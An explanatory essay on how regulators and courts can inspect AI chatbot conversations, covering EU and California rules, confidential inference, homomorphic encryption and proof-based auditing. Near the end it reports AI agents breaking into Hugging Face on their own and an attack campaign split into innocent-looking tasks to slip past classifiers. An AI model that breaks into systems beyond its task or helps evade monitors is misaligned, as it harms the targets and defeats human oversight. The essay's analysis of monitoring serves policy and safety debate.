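The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on records and access, which the EU amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The record-keeping duties cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, so they usually don't apply to a general chatbot. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

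From then on, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's guide to the Act, the records should help people spot situations in which the system may become dangerous, follow its performance on the market, and monitor it in use. None of this requires a verbatim copy of every conversation. An entry might show only that the system rejected application 4,107 at 10:32. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input behind each match.

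Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep logs that are under their control for at least six months. The technical details are still unsettled. By October 2026, only one of the Act's harmonised standards, the one on quality management, had been published, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Powers of access took effect sooner, in August 2026. Under *Article 74*, authorities can see a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess the system and other audits have proved insufficient. The Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case for ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and to retain data. Its inspectors can also enter premises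 and copy records, so they can read any conversations the company holds that are relevant to enforcing the Act. But a company can retain only data that it has, and neither power expressly requires it to make unreadable conversations readable.

A further set of rules, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests prompt guardrails, content classifiers and abuse detection. Software can run all of these without showing the content to a person. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. An operator that can't read its users' conversations will observe very little misuse, so it would have to rely more on reports.

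California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers how models and companies behave and doesn't require developers to hand over users' conversations.

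Courts have gone furthest in opening AI outputs to inspection. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but in November the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

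Individual users' conversations also end up in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Washington Post review that found them in 12 public cases over two years. In one, a teenager was suing several social media companies, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. He had asked the chatbot what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome, but the user in the earlier settlement example would fear a similar disclosure.

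| Legal duty | Applies from | Degree of inspection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly checks and aggregates; reading for biometric matches |
| EU AI Office's powers of inspection | August 2026 | Reading, where the company holds relevant content |
| EU bans on abusive images | December 2026 | Checking that safeguards work |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Checking that the company follows its framework; incident reports, but no routine reading |
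| Court orders for chat logs | Case by case | Reading |

An operator could therefore meet most of the regulatory duties without being able to read the conversations. Court orders would be harder to comply with, because the parties want the text itself.

### How confidential inference works

In an ordinary service, the answer first appears in plain text on the operator's computers, which is why no route to the regulator can hide it from the operator. Confidential inference has the model produce the answer inside a trusted execution environment, where the operator isn't supposed to be able to look. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and the maker of Claude, sets out a design. Its version with encryption all the way from the user to the model works like this:

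1. The operator loads a program into the trusted execution environment. The hardware blocks access to the program's memory, even by the computer's own operating system, and disables debugging tools.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a fresh public key. This statement is the attestation, and the matching private key never leaves the protected area.
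3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the attested program can decrypt it.
4. The operator's other software passes the encrypted prompt along without being able to read it.
5. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the user.
6. The user's software decrypts the answer.

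The operator is now an excluded reader that receives only encrypted text and its size and timing. The secrecy comes from a key that the operator lacks, not from noise. A key server can protect the model's weights in a similar way by checking the attestation before it releases the decryption key.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Someone has to read the source code to confirm that it doesn't copy conversations elsewhere, and then confirm that the running program came from that source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get exactly the same program. If only the operator compiles it, users have to trust that the operator added nothing.

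The fingerprint may not identify the model either, because in this design the program is a general loader that can run many models, with the weights supplied separately. A regulator who wanted to know which model gave an answer would need the program to report a fingerprint of the weights too.

Some companies already offer private services of this kind. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, runs its models in a trusted execution environment and keeps the keys to saved chats on users' devices. Marlinspike says that only users can read their chats, according to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. The browser company Brave offers a service that should hide users' requests even from Brave itself. Antipov (2026), in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, cautions that it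 doesn't yet offer an absolute guarantee of privacy.

### How much to trust the hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into those built into the underlying technology and those the operator introduces. An operator might leave a debugging mode switched on, or fail to withdraw a retired program's access to the keys after someone finds a flaw in the program. An attacker might tamper with the computers the operator uses to build the software. Careful engineering and outside audits can reduce these risks.

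The built-in risks are harder for an operator to remove. They include flaws in processors, malicious components from suppliers and theft of the keys that sign attestations. Graphics processors are another weak point, because large models need them and they are physically separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. Operators can instead attach an ordinary graphics processor to the protected area, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure. The scheme also depends on ciphers. Torpey (2026) reports in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms.

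Physical access is the most awkward problem for a user who distrusts the operator. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment, connected to a server's memory, to extract keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for an unprotected program. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make an attack not "economically or logically viable". An AI company could easily afford the equipment, but it would also need the expertise, and its staff would have to keep the attack secret.

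The protection is stronger if the AI company rents its computers from a cloud provider. To read the conversations, the company would then have to persuade the provider to open up the machines, or bypass the protection in software. The provider could still attack the hardware itself, but it may have less interest in what the conversations contain.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether trusted execution environments on a company's servers solve the privacy problem in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's own device. They contrast AI features with encrypted messaging, where mathematics helps guarantee that the company can't read the messages. This distinction is sound because end-to-end encryption keeps the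 readable text off the company's computers, whereas confidential inference puts it there and relies on the hardware to stop the company from reading it. Confidential inference is still much better than an ordinary service, where staff with the right permissions can open the log.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware with the text, because the server never decrypts it. Suppose a user wants a server to add 3 and 4 without seeing either number. The user adds a secret random number to each, 4,817 to the first and 2,260 to the second, and sends 4,820 and 2,264. The server returns the sum, 7,084. The user subtracts both secret numbers and gets 7.

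This trick works only for addition. A fully homomorphic scheme also lets the server multiply encrypted numbers, and the two operations together can approximate everything a language model computes. Each operation adds a small error to the encrypted result, so the server must periodically reduce the error with a procedure called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation. Otherwise, the errors would build up and make the answer wrong. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, list other difficulties, such as approximating the steps in a model that are neither addition nor multiplication. They judged that existing systems were still far from practical deployment.

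On 30 November 2026 the company Belfort released Bel-0, a public chatbot that works this way. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and puts its speed at more than 20 times that of the best academic prototypes. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on eight Nvidia B200 processors. Belfort's *Current limitations* is frank about the drawbacks:

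| Limit | Bel-0 today |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1.7 tokens per second |
| Length | 513 tokens for prompt and answer together, with at most 128 for the prompt |
| Conversation | One prompt and one answer, with no follow-up |
| Users | One at a time |
| Keys | One secret key shared by everyone who uses the preview |
| Visible to the server | Time, network address and size of each request |
| Correctness | No proof that the server ran the right model |

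The three pages of settlement advice from the earlier example would take about 2,000 tokens, roughly four times the limit. Without the limit, the user would wait about 20 minutes for the advice.

The preview provides no real confidentiality because its users share a key whose seed Belfort publishes. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can decrypt it, and the company tells people to use test data only. Testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, but the server then needs about 45 gigabytes of additional key material per user, or 45 petabytes for a million users. Belfort plans to serve many users at once in 2027 and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

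Practical schemes of this kind generally rely on structured lattices with much larger components than ML-KEM's. The quantum attack Anthropic announced in November could therefore matter more for them than for ML-KEM.

Homomorphic encryption also makes inspection harder. The server could run a misuse classifier on the encrypted text, but the result would be encrypted under the user's key, so neither the operator nor the regulator could read it without the user's help. In a trusted execution environment, the program can process the text unencrypted and send the result to anyone its code allows.

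### Three ways to add inspection

An operator could let a regulator inspect a service without showing everything to everyone. The method determines who can read the conversations and whom or what people have to trust.

| Method | Who can read the content | What the regulator learns | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy encrypted to the regulator's key | User and regulator | Every copied conversation | The hardware and its program, and the regulator's care with its key |
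| Attested classifier | User only | Which answers broke a rule, or how many | The hardware and its program, the classifier's accuracy and whoever sets the rule |
| Zero-knowledge proof made by the operator | User and operator | Whether a stated claim is true | The mathematics, and a complete record of the answers |

#### A copy for the regulator

The program inside the trusted execution environment can encrypt each conversation for both the user and the regulator, using a session key as described earlier. The operator stores the encrypted file but can't open it. As long as the hardware is secure, this achieves arrangement 3, in which the regulator can read the answers but the operator can't.

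The operator could still lose or withhold files. If the program numbers and signs every record, the regulator can at least spot a gap in the sequence. The program can also limit what the regulator receives. At the service with a hundred million answers a day, it might choose one answer in a thousand at random and encrypt only those for the regulator, who would be unable to read the other 99.9%.

Another safeguard is to split the regulator's key between two bodies, such as the regulator and a court. One gets a string of random digits, and the other gets the key combined with that string, as in a one-time pad. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, so the regulator can't open a file without the court's help.

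The main objection comes from a long dispute over police access to encrypted messages. Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security experts argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that such "exceptional access" would make everyone less secure. They had three main technical reasons:

1. Modern systems often discard each session key after use, so that someone who later steals a long-term key can't read old messages. A key kept for the authorities undoes this protection.
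2. Access mechanisms make systems more complex, and complexity creates security flaws.
3. The keys would be a valuable target. Whoever stole them could read everything they protected.

They also asked which governments would get access to a service that people use worldwide. An AI company with customers in Europe, India and the United States would face the same question.

In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into US telephone companies and copied information that the authorities had requested under court orders. If an AI service had a single regulator key, one theft could similarly expose a month's answers, or three billion files. Sampling one answer in a thousand would cut this to three million, and splitting the key between two institutions would force a thief to break into both.

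The objection matters more for a confidential service than for an ordinary AI company. An ordinary company already keeps readable logs, so giving a regulator an encrypted copy adds one more place the logs could leak from. In a confidential service, the regulator's key would create the first outside reader.

#### A classifier that reports only violations

The program can instead run a classifier, a second model that scores each answer against a rule and reports only the answers that break it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program to use people's data only as inference requires, so a classifier would be an exception to their design. Because the attestation covers the program, users could at least confirm that it runs the published classifier, if the fingerprint includes the classifier's weights.

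Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the day's hundred million answers break the rule, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 real violations and about 100,000 answers that break no rule, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the program then opens every flagged conversation to human reviewers, they will read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people a day.

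These reports reveal only about 0.01 bits per answer on average, but that average doesn't reflect the harm to someone the program reports for discussing terrorism. The program could reduce this harm by reporting only a noisy total, which would be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a problem is growing.

Setting the rule is also a source of power. A classifier built to detect bomb-making instructions could be updated to detect support for a banned political party. Users would see from the fingerprint that the classifier had changed, but they couldn't easily tell from its weights what it now detects. Publishing the classifier would let outsiders test it, but it would also help people evade it. Letting independent auditors test it in private is a reasonable compromise, though it requires trusting them.

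#### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard example, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds them behind their back, secretly swaps them or not, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would be right only half the time, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

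For AI outputs, the operator would first publish a commitment to each answer, which fixes the text without revealing it. The operator would also commit to a classifier that the regulator had approved. The regulator would then pick some answers at random, and the operator would prove that the classifier rates each of them harmless. The regulator would never see the answers and wouldn't need to trust the operator's hardware.

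But the operator has to know the text to make the proof, so the method suits arrangement 1, in which the operator reads the answers and an outside monitor doesn't. In a confidential service, the user's device or the program in the trusted execution environment would have to make the proof instead. Bel-0, by contrast, hides the text from the operator but can't show that the computation was correct.

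Proofs also take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved the result of one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving all of the day's hundred million answers would take about a million machines running around the clock, while proving a random sample of 1,000 would take only about ten. But a sample that small would usually miss rare violations. Smaller classifiers and newer methods would reduce the computing needed.

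The operator can prove only mathematically precise claims. It can prove, for example, that a particular classifier gave an answer a low score, but not that the advice was good. The operator could also leave the worst answers out of its commitments. To prevent this, users could receive a copy of the commitment with every answer, so that anyone whose answer was left out could complain.

### Who should be able to look

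Marlinspike objects to how AI companies now look for misuse. In an interview published in November 2026, he described a system that scores everything users do for "badness" and sends the worst of it to human reviewers. He called it "a machinery of mass surveillance", larger and more efficient than any before it. He said chatbots are really "a huge group chat", though they feel like private conversations. He wants companies to monitor their models instead of their users, using narrow models that each check the general models for one kind of bad behaviour.

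Others can point to crimes that monitoring has exposed. TechSpot describes a ChatGPT user in Florida, Darren Zhou, who repeatedly wrote about plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police. The police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI says it may contact the police when its reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others, but it hasn't said how often it does so.

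Monitoring models would probably not have helped in that case, because the danger came from the user. Marlinspike's proposal instead suits AI systems that misbehave on their own, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Regulators can investigate some of this misbehavior without seeing anyone's private conversations, by putting their own questions to the model. The EU AI Office's power to demand access to a system seems well suited to such testing, though tests can miss failures that occur only in real use.

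Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, after splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. A classifier that checks each answer separately could miss such a campaign. One that keeps a history for every account would be more likely to detect it, but would also come closer to the surveillance that Marlinspike describes.

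Nobody has published figures that show whether the benefits of monitoring AI conversations justify the loss of privacy. OpenAI disclosed data from just over 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, while its software examined the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. But these disclosures are a poor measure of harm prevented, since a company may also stop misuse by closing an account.

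Much of the disagreement disappears when the user wants the regulator to look. A user with a complaint about the settlement advice can hand over the conversation, and a signature from the trusted execution environment would prove that it is genuine, so the regulator wouldn't need a key. The cases that remain hard are when the user is the suspect or doesn't know that the advice was harmful.

Police can still get some evidence about a suspect who uses a confidential service. TechSpot notes that they often don't need records from an AI company and may be able to find the chats on the suspect's phone. They do lose the early warning, because they have to suspect someone before they can search a phone. An attested classifier could preserve some of that warning without giving the operator a readable log, but it would have to examine every user's conversations.
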